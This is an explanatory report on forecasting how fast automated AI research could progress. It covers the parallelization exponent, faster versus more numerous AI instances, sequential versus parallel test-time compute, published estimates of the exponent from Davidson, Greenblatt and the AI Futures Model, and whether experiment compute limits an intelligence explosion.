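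Some methods raise speed at little extra cost. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all of them in one pass. Erdil calculates that if the large model accepts 80% of the guesses, this doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, from 35 to 71 tokens per second, and raises the cost per token by only 12%. This speedup is a better use of money than extra instances whenever λ is below 0.86. Smaller models are also faster. As a rule of thumb, speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights, so a model a quarter of the size runs twice as fast.

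Erdil also estimates how much customers value speed. He assumes that they choose the service with the highest speed^α / price and finds that an α (alpha) of about 3 fits the services on the market. A research organization with a fixed budget faces the same choice, with α = (1 − λ)/λ, so α is 3 when λ is 0.25 and only 1 when λ is 0.5. Many customers value speed because a person is waiting for the reply, so Erdil's estimate is not evidence about λ in research. But it suggests that an organization with a λ of 0.5 might do better with a slower, cheaper service than the usual one.

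### Why a severe penalty need not mean slow progress

Tom Davidson, whose model of AI progress includes a parallelization penalty, argues that a severe penalty (a low λ) makes it much more valuable to run fewer copies at higher speed. He thinks a low λ could even increase the boost to research when AI first replaces human researchers, though forecasters often treat it as a reason to expect little from automated research.

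Suppose 1,000 people work in a field, and a developer has enough computing power to run 10,000 instances that each do the work of one person at human speed. If it runs all 10,000, research goes 5 times as fast at λ = 0.7 and 2.5 times as fast at λ = 0.4. If it instead runs 200 instances at 50 times human speed, research goes 16 times as fast at λ = 0.7 and 26 times as fast at λ = 0.4. The speedup is now larger under the more severe penalty, λ = 0.4, because going from 1,000 researchers to 200 slows research less.

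The example assumes that faster tokens cost no more. If they cost twice as much, the developer can run only 100 fast instances, and the boosts fall to 10-fold at λ = 0.7 and 20-fold at λ = 0.4. The argument still holds if faster tokens cost moderately more, but not if a 50-fold speedup is impossible or extremely expensive. Experiments that take days to run also limit the boost, whatever the value of λ.

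A related problem, raised by a reader of Davidson's model, is that forecasters apply the penalty λ to speedups that add no parallel work. If AI takes over the coding, and coding is half of the research cycle, the same number of researchers work twice as fast, so λ should not apply. Modeling this speedup as a doubling of researchers would give a 62% gain at λ = 0.7, when output has doubled.

### Many short runs or one long run

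An organization can spend eight instance-hours on one long run, or on 16 half-hour runs and keep the best result. Wijk and colleagues (2024) tested this choice in *RE-Bench*, a benchmark from METR, which measures the abilities of AI models. The benchmark has seven open-ended research tasks, such as making a program run faster on a chip. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 1 means matching a strong reference solution. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

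With a total of two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. Splitting the total time into half-hour runs worked best for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while two-hour runs worked best for OpenAI's o1-preview. The agents often failed to build on their own progress, so starting a new run helped them more than continuing the same one.

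Based on the best-of-N figures given earlier, the best of 16 independent short runs is on average 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical short run. One long run is the better choice only if it beats a typical short run by more than that. If the short runs have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls to 1.25 standard deviations. The short runs can also take place at the same time, so they finish in half an hour instead of eight hours.

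To pick the best run, the organization needs a score it can trust. *RE-Bench* calculated scores automatically, but many research results can't be scored that way. If someone spends an hour judging each result, 16 short runs take 16 hours to judge, while the single long run takes one hour.

Models from 2026 can keep working much longer than those in *RE-Bench*. Anthropic reports that in its own tests, Claude Fable 5.2 worked on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinated hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. It does not report what shorter runs totaling the same hours would have achieved. Anthropic's nine automated alignment researchers, described earlier, are better evidence because their five days of work received a score. But they also shared their findings, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of long runs from that of working together.

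A long project doesn't need long sessions if each session can build on earlier ones. In Carlini's compiler project, the code, tests and notes preserved progress across nearly 2,000 separate sessions. The half-hour runs in *RE-Bench* didn't build on each other, because each one started from the original solution.

### Sequential and parallel test-time compute

The same choice arises when a model answers a single question. Test-time compute is the computing power used to answer the question rather than to train the model. The model can use it sequentially, by reasoning longer and revising its work, or in parallel, by producing several answers, with one chosen by vote or by a checker.

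One long chain of reasoning works better than many short ones when each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose a problem requires ten decisions, each with two options and each dependent on the previous ones. An attempt that works through all ten can solve it, but one that stops after the first has to guess the other nine and succeeds on average once in 512 tries. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) proved that one long chain can match exponentially many short ones on problems of this kind. They used the task of deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, and confirmed the advantage in experiments with language models.

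But longer reasoning does not always help. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made reasoning models continue past the point where they would normally stop, and accuracy rose at first and then fell. Splitting the same number of tokens among several independent chains and taking a majority vote gave higher accuracy. The questions were mostly mathematical problems that fit into one chain, so extra thinking gave the model more chances to abandon a correct answer.

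Parallel attempts help most when each attempt is unlikely to succeed and a checker can recognize a correct answer. Without a checker, the organization has to rely on a vote among the answers, which works only if the correct answer is the most common one. If 40% of attempts give the right answer and 45% give the same wrong answer, more attempts make the vote more likely to pick the wrong one. Voting also can't choose among research proposals that all differ.

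An organization can combine the two methods by letting each instance reason long enough to complete a full attempt, then adding parallel attempts until their results become too similar to justify running more. Shortening each attempt to run more of them is a mistake if none of them can finish the problem.

### Accumulating errors and the cost of restarting

Small error rates matter more in long runs. An instance that makes an uncorrected mistake in 1% of its steps has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one. At 0.1%, the chance is 90%. The number of steps it has an even chance of completing without a mistake rises from 69 to 693, so an instance that learns to catch nine out of ten of these mistakes can work about ten times as long.

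Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues had models carry out long, simple tasks for which they already had the plan and knowledge they needed. The models made more errors when their context contained their own earlier errors. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it. Starting a new session removes the old errors from the context, which may be why Cursor's agents needed regular restarts.

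Checking a long task at intervals and redoing only the faulty part takes much less work than starting over. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of an error, and one error spoils the result. An organization that checks only at the end, and starts over after each failure, needs 273 steps on average to get one correct result. If it checks after every ten steps and repeats only the faulty ten, it needs 111. If each check takes as much work as two steps, the average rises to 133. This works only if the checks find the errors, and a subtle flaw in an experiment may show up only in a much later result.

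A restart loses any information the instance had not written down, such as why it rejected an approach. The new session also has to work out the project's current state. If this takes 20 minutes, it uses two thirds of a half-hour session but only 4% of an eight-hour session.

Long contexts are expensive, however, because the model has to read a stored record of the earlier text for every new token. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, Erdil calculates that reading this record for a 100,000-token context costs about $6 per million output tokens. Batching doesn't reduce this cost, since every request has its own record. DeepSeek-V3 stores its record more compactly, so it has to read only about a sixth as much.

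Customers pay for long contexts as well. If an instance of Fable 5.2 has 500,000 tokens in its context, rereading them from storage costs 10 cents per model call, or $100 for 1,000 calls. If each call produces 500 tokens of output, the output costs only $20. Restarting from a 20,000-token summary would cut the rereading cost to $4. An organization should therefore restart an instance when most of its context no longer matters, and let it continue when the work still depends on the details.

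### Which to choose for which task

| Type of task | What to buy first | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing many known options | More instances at standard speed | Enough chips to run the experiments at the same time |
| A long chain of reasoning or coding steps | Faster instances | λ is below the break-even value, and little time goes to waiting |
| Experiments that run for days | More experiments in parallel, at standard speed | The experiments don't depend on one another |
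| A hard problem with a reliable automatic check | Many independent attempts | Each attempt is long enough to reach a solution |
| Improving one system step by step | Longer runs with checkpoints | Checks find errors early |
| A large project whose instances often wait for one another | Fewer, faster instances | The sequential steps consist of thinking, not of running experiments |

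## Choosing a value for the parallelization exponent

Forecasters of AI progress mostly use a λ between 0.4 and 0.75, while economists who estimate it from data on human research get about 0.2 on average. Having a hundred times as many researchers would multiply progress by 2.5 if λ is 0.2 and by 32 if it is 0.75. The two groups disagree less than these numbers suggest, because some of the estimates apply to coders, others to a company's whole research staff, and others to national spending on research.

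### The values in use

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which forecasts how quickly AI will go from automating a fifth of tasks to automating all of them, uses a default exponent of 0.7. The model raises each period's research on hardware and software to this power before adding it to the running total. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, used Davidson's value to estimate how fast research labor at AI companies has grown. He guessed that staff had roughly tripled each year while average quality fell, so that the quality-adjusted workforce only doubled. With λ = 0.7, each doubling has the same effect as keeping the staff unchanged and having them work 1.6 times as fast.

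In a reply to Greenblatt, Davidson wrote that he would now use a median of about 0.4. He added that there is little evidence to determine the number precisely, and that Tamay Besiroglu, who has studied returns to research, saw some support for values as low as 0.2. Greenblatt objected to both and gave 0.55 as his own median for the increases in staff that matter in practice.

The AI Futures Model forecasts when AI will automate coding and then the rest of AI research. It uses an exponent of about 0.5 for coding labor and 0.65 for experiment compute. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which introduced this version in December 2025, only some of the model's parameter values are based on data, and the others are intuitive guesses.

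*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a parallelization exponent (λ) of 0.75 for the economy as a whole. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their 2020 study of research productivity, which many forecasters rely on. The low values come from regressions. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined published estimates and found an average of around 0.2, and *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier studies with estimates from 0.10 to 0.85.

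| Source | λ | What it applies to | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's takeoff model | 0.7 | All research on AI hardware and software | Default chosen by Davidson |
| Davidson, in reply to Greenblatt | 0.4 | Research labor, possibly with compute shortages included | Judgment |
| Greenblatt, first estimate | 0.7 | Quality-adjusted staff at AI companies | Borrowed from Davidson |
| Greenblatt, after the exchange | 0.55 | The same, for likely increases in staff | Judgment |
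| AI Futures Model | 0.5 | Coding labor only | Developers' estimate |
| AI Futures Model | 0.65 | Experiment compute | Developers' estimate |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.75 | Researchers in the whole economy | Assumption |
| Bloom and colleagues | 1 | Research effort in the economy and in single industries | Assumption |
| Sequeira and Neves | About 0.2 | Research staff, spending and other inputs | Average of published regressions |
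| Studies listed in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* | 0.10 to 0.85 | Research inputs in one or more countries | Separate regressions |

In *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)*, Kannegieter tested how much the parallelization exponent, λ, matters in Davidson's model. With Davidson's best-guess settings and λ = 0.7, the model predicted full automation in 2040, and lowering λ to 0.1 delayed it by five years. The delay was shorter with aggressive settings, which gave full automation in 2027 at λ = 0.7, and longer with conservative ones. The predicted dates are outdated because both computing power and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected.

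### Why growth records can't settle it

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write Jones's formula in terms of growth rates:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of technology, I is research input and θ is a constant. The exponent β, which equals 1 − φ in the notation used earlier, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If technology and research input both grow at steady rates, the right-hand side has to stay constant, so the rising I^λ must exactly offset the falling A^(−β). This happens when

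λ / β = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research input

Growth records therefore reveal only the ratio. For the economy, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that research input grows by 4% a year and technology by 1.25%, which gives a ratio of 0.31. Each row of the following table fits that history equally well, but the rows differ about what would happen if the number of researchers suddenly rose tenfold:

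| λ | β | Growth of technology right after the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 12.5% a year |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 7.0% |
| 0.4 | 1.28 | 3.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 2.0% |

If research input keeps growing by 4% a year after the jump, technology eventually reaches about twice the level it would have had without the jump, whichever row is right. It gets there much sooner if λ is high.

Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ is 1 so that they could estimate β in their study of whether ideas are getting harder to find. Their results are therefore not evidence that research can be done in parallel without loss. If the true λ is 0.5, the true β is half their estimate.

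A sudden change in the number of researchers could make it possible to estimate λ and β separately, because λ determines the immediate response and β determines the later slowdown. Human research fields seldom provide such a test, because they usually grow gradually, and those that expand quickly tend to get new equipment and new ideas at the same time.

Research input is hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues use computer chess as an example. The input could be the people working on the best chess programs, or everyone in the world working on game-playing programs, and in a young field the first number can grow far faster than the second. The chess program Stockfish also suddenly became much more efficient in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks, and the number of people working on it hardly explains the timing.

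Erdil and colleagues suggest that any measure of research input should at least let the data rule out a λ of 0, the value at which the number of researchers has no effect on progress. Nobody believes λ is 0, yet often no available measure of input fits the data significantly better than that assumption does. For small datasets, they recommend Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior beliefs about the parameters. When the data contain little information about λ, the estimate largely reflects the prior.

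Some questions can be answered without a value for λ. Cunningham and colleagues express the return to research as a single ratio in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They multiply this ratio by how strongly better software raises AI capabilities and by how strongly better capabilities raise research effort. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* likewise uses one parameter, r, for both effects, but treats the initial speedup from automated research as a separate quantity. Only estimating that initial speedup requires λ, as long as later gains come from running more copies.

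The exponent doesn't apply to gains in speed. If r is 1 and each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of copies, each doubling takes as long as the last. If efficiency gains go into speed instead, the corresponding return is r/λ, which is 1.4 at λ = 0.7 and 2.5 at λ = 0.4. This is why Davidson thinks a lower λ makes accelerating progress slightly more likely. A lower λ implies that the growth in staff added less effective research than it seemed to, so each unit of effective research must have achieved more.

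### What the regressions measured

The average of 0.2 combines studies that measured research input in different ways. Sequeira and Neves found higher estimates in studies that counted research labor and lower ones in studies that used a country's population as a stand-in. Estimates were also higher in studies that used instrumental variables, a technique that looks only at changes in research input that have an outside cause. Random errors in measuring an input pull its estimated exponent towards 0. Instrumental variables can remove that bias, so the true average may be above 0.2. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor certain results.

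The choice of statistical model can matter as much as the data. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* lists three sets of estimates from one Porter and Stern study of OECD countries. The first model gives 0.39 to 0.48. The second, which includes international spillovers and changes in research productivity over time, gives 0.30 to 0.85. The third, which includes spillovers through region, language and trade, gives 0.20 to 0.36. The paper also lists several older American patent studies, with exponents between 0.12 and 0.34. Patents are a poor measure of research output because a change in patent law can change the number of patents even when research hasn't changed.

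A λ of 0.2 doesn't rule out high returns in the long run. A companion analysis, *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018), found that existing knowledge helps new research strongly, with a φ close to but below 1. If λ is 0.2, raising φ from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles r from 1 to 2, so a forecaster shouldn't take λ from one study and φ from another.

The regressions suggest that λ for human research is well below 1. But they are weak evidence about the return from copying researchers within one company, since most concern countries or industries and many use patent counts.

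### Where the exponent enters the AI Futures Model

Davidson's exponent and the AI Futures Model's 0.5 aren't interchangeable, because Davidson's applies to research as a whole and the model's applies only to coding, several steps before the final result.

The first step is coding labor. For each coding task, the model adds the work of people and AI. It then combines the tasks so that extra labor on one can only slightly make up for a shortage on another:

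coding labor L = (average over all tasks of labor^(−2))^(−1/2)

Suppose AI can do half of the tasks and supplies 100 times the original labor on them. All the human coders move to the other half, which doubles the labor there. L is then 2.8 times its original value. Ten times as many AI copies would raise L by less than 0.1%, because the labor on the human half now limits it. Once AI can do every task, L rises in proportion to the number of copies.

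The second step raises L to the power 0.5 to convert it to an equivalent speedup. If L is 2.8 times its original value, coding goes 1.7 times as fast. L includes AI's efficiency at coding, so the model discounts a faster copy as much as an additional one, although λ shouldn't apply to speed.

Next, the model combines the result with experiment compute C to get experiment throughput, the rate at which the company gets through experiments:

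throughput = (α × C^(0.65ρ) + (1 − α) × L^(0.5ρ))^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

Here α is the weight of compute, and the negative ρ means that a shortage of either coding labor or compute limits the total. If both have equal weight and start at 1, multiplying coding labor by ten raises throughput 1.7-fold, and multiplying both by ten raises it 3.7-fold.

The fourth step multiplies throughput by research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The model scores the median human researcher at 1 and someone at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7, and uses the average across a company's researchers. AI replaces the people whose taste is worse than its own, which raises the average. After that, adding copies of the same AI doesn't change the average, but a better AI raises it. Doubling research taste doubles research effort. With the equal weights assumed above, doubling research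 effort by adding coding labor takes about 19 times as much labor.

The model's last step converts research effort into software efficiency, with a term for ideas getting harder to find but no further exponent for parallel work. More copies therefore raise coding labor and, through it, experiment throughput, but not research taste or experiment compute. In the equal-weights example, ten times as many coding copies produce 1.7 times the progress, even if AI can do all the coding. Applying the model's exponent of 0.5 to research as a whole would instead give 3.2 times.

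The model probably understates how much copies can improve research taste, since a company could have many instances propose experiments and run only the best proposals. A reader of the model also doubted that an average is the right measure for people, because the best researchers often set the direction for everyone else. One of the developers replied that they had intended to try another method but ran out of time.

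The AI Futures Project has since added two ways to estimate when AI will automate coding, one based on how much AI already speeds up developers and one based on revenue. The exponent seems to have stayed the same. In a discussion of the model's estimates for the start of 2026, a developer explained that it still uses the square root of the factor by which coding capacity grows. If AI adds as much capacity as 80% more coders would, coding speed in the model rises by a factor of 1.34.

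### A thousand researchers or one fast researcher

An exponent is easier to judge as a comparison between a large team and a smaller, faster one:

| λ | 1,000 researchers match one researcher working | 1,000 researchers match 100 researchers working |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast |
| 0.4 | 16 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast |
| 0.55 | 45 times as fast | 3.5 times as fast |
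| 0.7 | 126 times as fast | 5.0 times as fast |

Greenblatt found both low values implausible by this test. If λ is 0.4, a thousand researchers and engineers of average skill at OpenAI produce only as much as one of them working 16 times as fast. Greenblatt thought it slightly plausible that OpenAI's best researcher, sped up that much, could compete with the whole company, but the formula compares people of average skill. He called 0.2 even more crazy. At that value, one average employee could do in four years what a thousand do in one.

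However, Greenblatt found 0.4 quite plausible for an increase from 100 researchers to 1,000, where it means only that the larger team matches the smaller one working 2.5 times as fast. For the whole range from one researcher to 1,000, he put 0.4 at about the 15th percentile of his estimates. If λ is 0.8 up to 100 researchers and 0.4 beyond that, 1,000 researchers match one researcher working 100 times as fast, which is much easier to believe than the 16 times implied by a constant λ of 0.4.

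Greenblatt also suspected that he and Davidson were discussing different quantities, and that Davidson's 0.4 included the effect of limited experiment compute. Greenblatt estimated that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times slower, which implies an exponent of about 0.4 for compute and leaves 0.6 for labor. Including this effect would turn a λ of 0.7 into 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 when labor grows and compute doesn't.

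Human specialization may also make low values seem less plausible for AI than they are. A thousand employees know many things that one employee couldn't learn quickly, even working at 16 times normal speed. One instance of an AI model already has most of the knowledge its copies have, so a thousand copies gain much less from specializing.

### What carries over from people to copies

Davidson gives two reasons why estimates from human research may make the penalty look too severe for AI. The first is that salaries rise when a field expands quickly. Suppose spending on a field doubles and progress rises by 41%, which suggests a λ of 0.5. If salaries rose by 20%, the money paid for only 67% more researchers, and the λ for researchers is 0.68. AI instances don't earn salaries, though chip prices can rise when many companies want more chips.

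The second reason is the fall in average quality described earlier. If the number of researchers doubles and the average skill drops by 10%, the effective number of researchers rises by 80%. The same 41% rise in progress then implies a λ of 0.59 instead of 0.5. With both corrections, the estimate based on spending rises from 0.5 to 0.85.

This may explain part of the gap between 0.7 and 0.4. Greenblatt applied 0.7 to a workforce that doubled after adjusting for quality, but the actual headcount tripled. Getting the same 1.6-fold speedup from the tripled headcount would require a λ of 0.44.

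These corrections apply only to estimates that contain the bias, so an exponent based on headcount needs no correction for salaries. Bloom and colleagues divide spending by researchers' wages, which removes much of the salary effect. However, Erdil and colleagues cite work suggesting that this adjustment may not fully account for newly hired researchers being less productive than average. Davidson thought his 0.7 might be too high for AI even after considering both effects.

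Copies of one model also tend to produce similar ideas, which lowers λ. Suppose 100 instances choose independently from effectively 20 equally popular ideas. They try about 19.9 different ideas, so λ is 0.65 for the increase from one instance to 100. If, for other reasons, output rises only as the number of distinct ideas to the power 0.7, the combined exponent is about 0.45.

Estimates of the exponent based on human researchers across a whole industry also include work that rival companies duplicate. This duplication matters when forecasting the industry's output, but not a single company's. In a discussion of Davidson's model, someone who favored a more severe parallelization penalty pointed out that Microsoft and Google won't merge their AI systems, and that clever assistants don't stop researchers at rival firms from pursuing the same goals.

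Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time improvement in how well researchers can work in parallel. This could raise the output of a team of any size without raising λ. If better coordination makes both a ten-instance team and a hundred-instance team 50% more productive, going from ten instances to a hundred still multiplies output by the same factor as before.

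Trammell also thinks that tools for dividing and combining research have historically improved about as fast as research needed them to. Data from several decades therefore reflect a workforce whose tools improved as it grew, whereas an organization that adds thousands of instances next month has to use the tools it already has. This is a reason to choose a lower λ for a sudden increase than for a gradual one.

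### Choosing a range and reporting the results

No published value is reliable enough to use alone. A forecaster can choose a range in five steps:

1. **Count the researchers in one unit.** Epoch AI's model of automation, *GATE* (2025), converts computing power to "digital workers", the number of people who would do the same amount of a task. If a company with 100 researchers adds 1,000 instances that each do a tenth of a person's work, its research labor doubles. Using the number of instances would make this look like an elevenfold increase.
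2. **Decide what else grows.** If experiment compute doesn't grow along with the instances, the model needs a separate term for it. An exponent that already includes the shortage, as Davidson's 0.4 may do, shouldn't be combined with such a term.
3. **Start from a value for the same input.** For a whole research staff with enough compute, 0.4 to 0.7 is a reasonable range, with 0.55 in the middle. It covers the values that Davidson and Greenblatt have used, but it rests on judgment and has no statistical meaning. An exponent for coding labor or national research spending needs conversion first.
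4. **Adjust for the organization.** Strong central planning and a long list of independent tasks favor the upper part of the range. Copies that choose their own work, or research in which each step depends on the last, favor the lower part. A result at 0.2 shows what would follow if the average of the regressions applied.
5. **Keep the model consistent with history.** A forecaster who changes λ in a model fitted to past growth should change β in the same proportion. Lowering λ alone makes past progress look slower than it was.

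For an increase to 30 times the original research labor, the results would be:

| λ | Progress compared with the original team |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 times |
| 0.4 | 3.9 times |
| 0.55 | 6.5 times |
| 0.7 | 10.8 times |

A forecaster who wants the average progress across possible values of λ should calculate progress for each value and then average the results. If λ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.7, a thousandfold increase in researchers multiplies progress by 16 or 126, an average of 71. Averaging the exponents first gives 0.55, which multiplies progress by only 45.

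It also helps to report the value of λ at which the conclusion changes. If a plan needs research to go five times as fast and the organization can afford 30 times the research labor, the plan works only if λ is above ln(5)/ln(30), or about 0.47. That threshold is inside the range of 0.4 to 0.7, so the organization should measure its own λ before committing the money. If the plan needs only a threefold speedup, the threshold is 0.32, and the plan works at every value in the range.

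## Checking whether experiment compute is the real limit

An organization that adds instances and sees little extra progress may conclude that its λ is low when it has run short of chips for experiments. If 100 instances share 1,000 chips, each can use ten, but 1,000 instances would have only one chip each.

The instances themselves also need chips to run on. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips, each instance occupies one of them, and research effort is the square root of the number of instances times the number of chips left over:

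| Instances | Chips left for experiments | Experiment chips per instance | Research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 9 | 3,000 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.11 | 3,000 |

Beyond 5,000 instances, every additional one reduces the total, and 9,000 instances achieve no more than 1,000.

Outsiders don't know how AI companies allocate their chips. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. They quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share can't have started above 1%, but it could now be almost anything. They also cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments.

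### A formula with two inputs

The square root in this example is a special case of the formula that economists usually use for two inputs:

research effort F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experiment compute, L is the labor of people and AI instances, and γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. As before, progress is proportional to F^λ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimizes its costs raises its compute per researcher by σ percent. At σ = 0, the two inputs work only in a fixed proportion, like trucks and drivers. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute limits how high research effort can go, no matter how many researchers are added. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and that limit disappears.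 At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). The AI Futures Model's ρ of −0.155 corresponds to a σ of 0.87.

Suppose compute and labor have equal weight, both start at 1, and labor then rises tenfold while compute stays the same. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and F is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and F is (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort with ten times the labor | 1.8 times | 4.3 times |
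| Progress, if λ is 0.7 | 1.5 times | 2.8 times |
| λ that someone who ignored compute would calculate | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Research effort with a hundred times the labor | 1.98 times | 30 times |

If compute had also risen tenfold, progress would have been 5 times as fast in both cases. At σ = 0.5, even unlimited labor can at most double research effort.

The best split of chips between running AI researchers and running experiments also depends on σ. Suppose a laboratory without human researchers divides its chips evenly, which is the best choice at the time, and then a software improvement lets each AI researcher instance run on a quarter of the hardware. The laboratory should now use 33% of its chips to run researchers if σ is 0.5, but 80% if σ is 2. A growing share of chips for researchers, such as OpenAI's, is only weak evidence that σ is high, since the share would also grow if coding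 agents had just become good enough to use.

### Two opposite estimates from the same companies

Forecasters have often borrowed σ from other industries, such as an estimate of 0.7 for capital and labor in US manufacturing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it for AI companies. They collected 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek covering 2014 to 2024, with data on headcount, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training.

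Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If the companies minimized their costs, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rose for each 1% rise in the price of labor relative to compute. With compute measured in calculations, the estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, which have grown quickly. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. This version gives an estimated σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, adding researchers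 brings no extra progress unless the number of experiments also rises.

| Data used | σ with compute in calculations | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar to the main ones. However, the estimate in the last row is 0.89, which is below 1, so calculating prices differently changes the result from substitutes to mild complements.

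The second version depends heavily on an assumed ratio of research compute to training compute. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the data, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's compute for the same year implies that the company used nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs, though part of this gap may come from different definitions of research. A constant error in the ratio would not affect either estimate of σ, but a change in the ratio over time would.

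Whitfill and Wu don't consider the question settled. The first version has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. Their data cover only four companies, and their method assumes that σ stayed the same over a decade in which the industry changed greatly. When they presented the results online, they leaned toward the second version but said their views had not changed much. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

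### How compute lowers the return to research

A shortage of experiment compute also affects whether automated research can accelerate itself. Such acceleration requires a return to research (r) above 1. Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated r from the number of published papers and the pace of software progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their central estimates as 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision.

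Ho and Whitfill then argued that these figures are too optimistic if better software adds AI researchers but not compute for their experiments. In that case, at σ = 1, doubling labor multiplies research effort by 2^(1 − γ) instead of 2, so r must be multiplied by 1 − γ. They estimated γ, the exponent on compute, from compute's share of research spending, because an input's exponent equals its share of the budget if a company minimizes its costs. They guessed that this share is 59% to 75% at AI companies and used two thirds. This cuts every estimate of r to a third, giving 0.63 for language models and 0.42 for computer vision, both well below 1.

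A second estimate uses OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Each year, compute spending grew about 3.7-fold, staff grew 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of language-model software roughly tripled. Weighting compute by two thirds and staff by one third gives an r of about 0.96 when both inputs grow and 0.32 when only labor grows.

The conclusion depends on the weight given to labor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.7 instead of one third, because labor makes up about 70% of research spending in US data. With that weight, the return is 1.3 for language models and 0.9 for computer vision. AI companies spend more of their budget on compute than most research organizations do, but the budget share may not reflect what compute contributes. In a discussion of Whitfill and Wu's results, one reader guessed that Anthropic would get 50% more output from twice the researchers and only 18%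 more from twice the chips, even though it spends more on chips than on researchers. Those guesses imply a labor weight of 0.71. Companies may also buy chips to serve customers or to prepare for automated research, in which case their spending would be weak evidence about current research.

Tadepalli's own model counts only the compute that the AI researchers run on, not the compute used for experiments. The paper states that it can't show whether a shortage of experiment compute would prevent progress from accelerating.

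### Better and cheaper experiments

Better researchers may need less compute for the same progress. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that better researchers could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop the unpromising ones early. Estimates of σ from manufacturing don't capture this, because they measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its median. Their median answer was six times.

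Davidson also tests σ by asking how fast AI software could improve with unlimited labor and today's compute. With equal weights for compute and labor, estimates of σ from the rest of the economy imply a maximum between 2 and 100 times the current pace. He finds a maximum below 10 times implausible and thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which implies a maximum of at least 32 times. He expects the exact value within this range to matter little until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. But with a thousand times the labor, the formula already gives 10 times the research effort at σ = 0.83 and 32 times at σ = 1.

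More efficient software could also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an improvement halves the number of chips needed for each instance and each experiment, the same hardware supports twice as many of both, and Ho and Whitfill's reduction to a third disappears. According to Forethought, past algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient.

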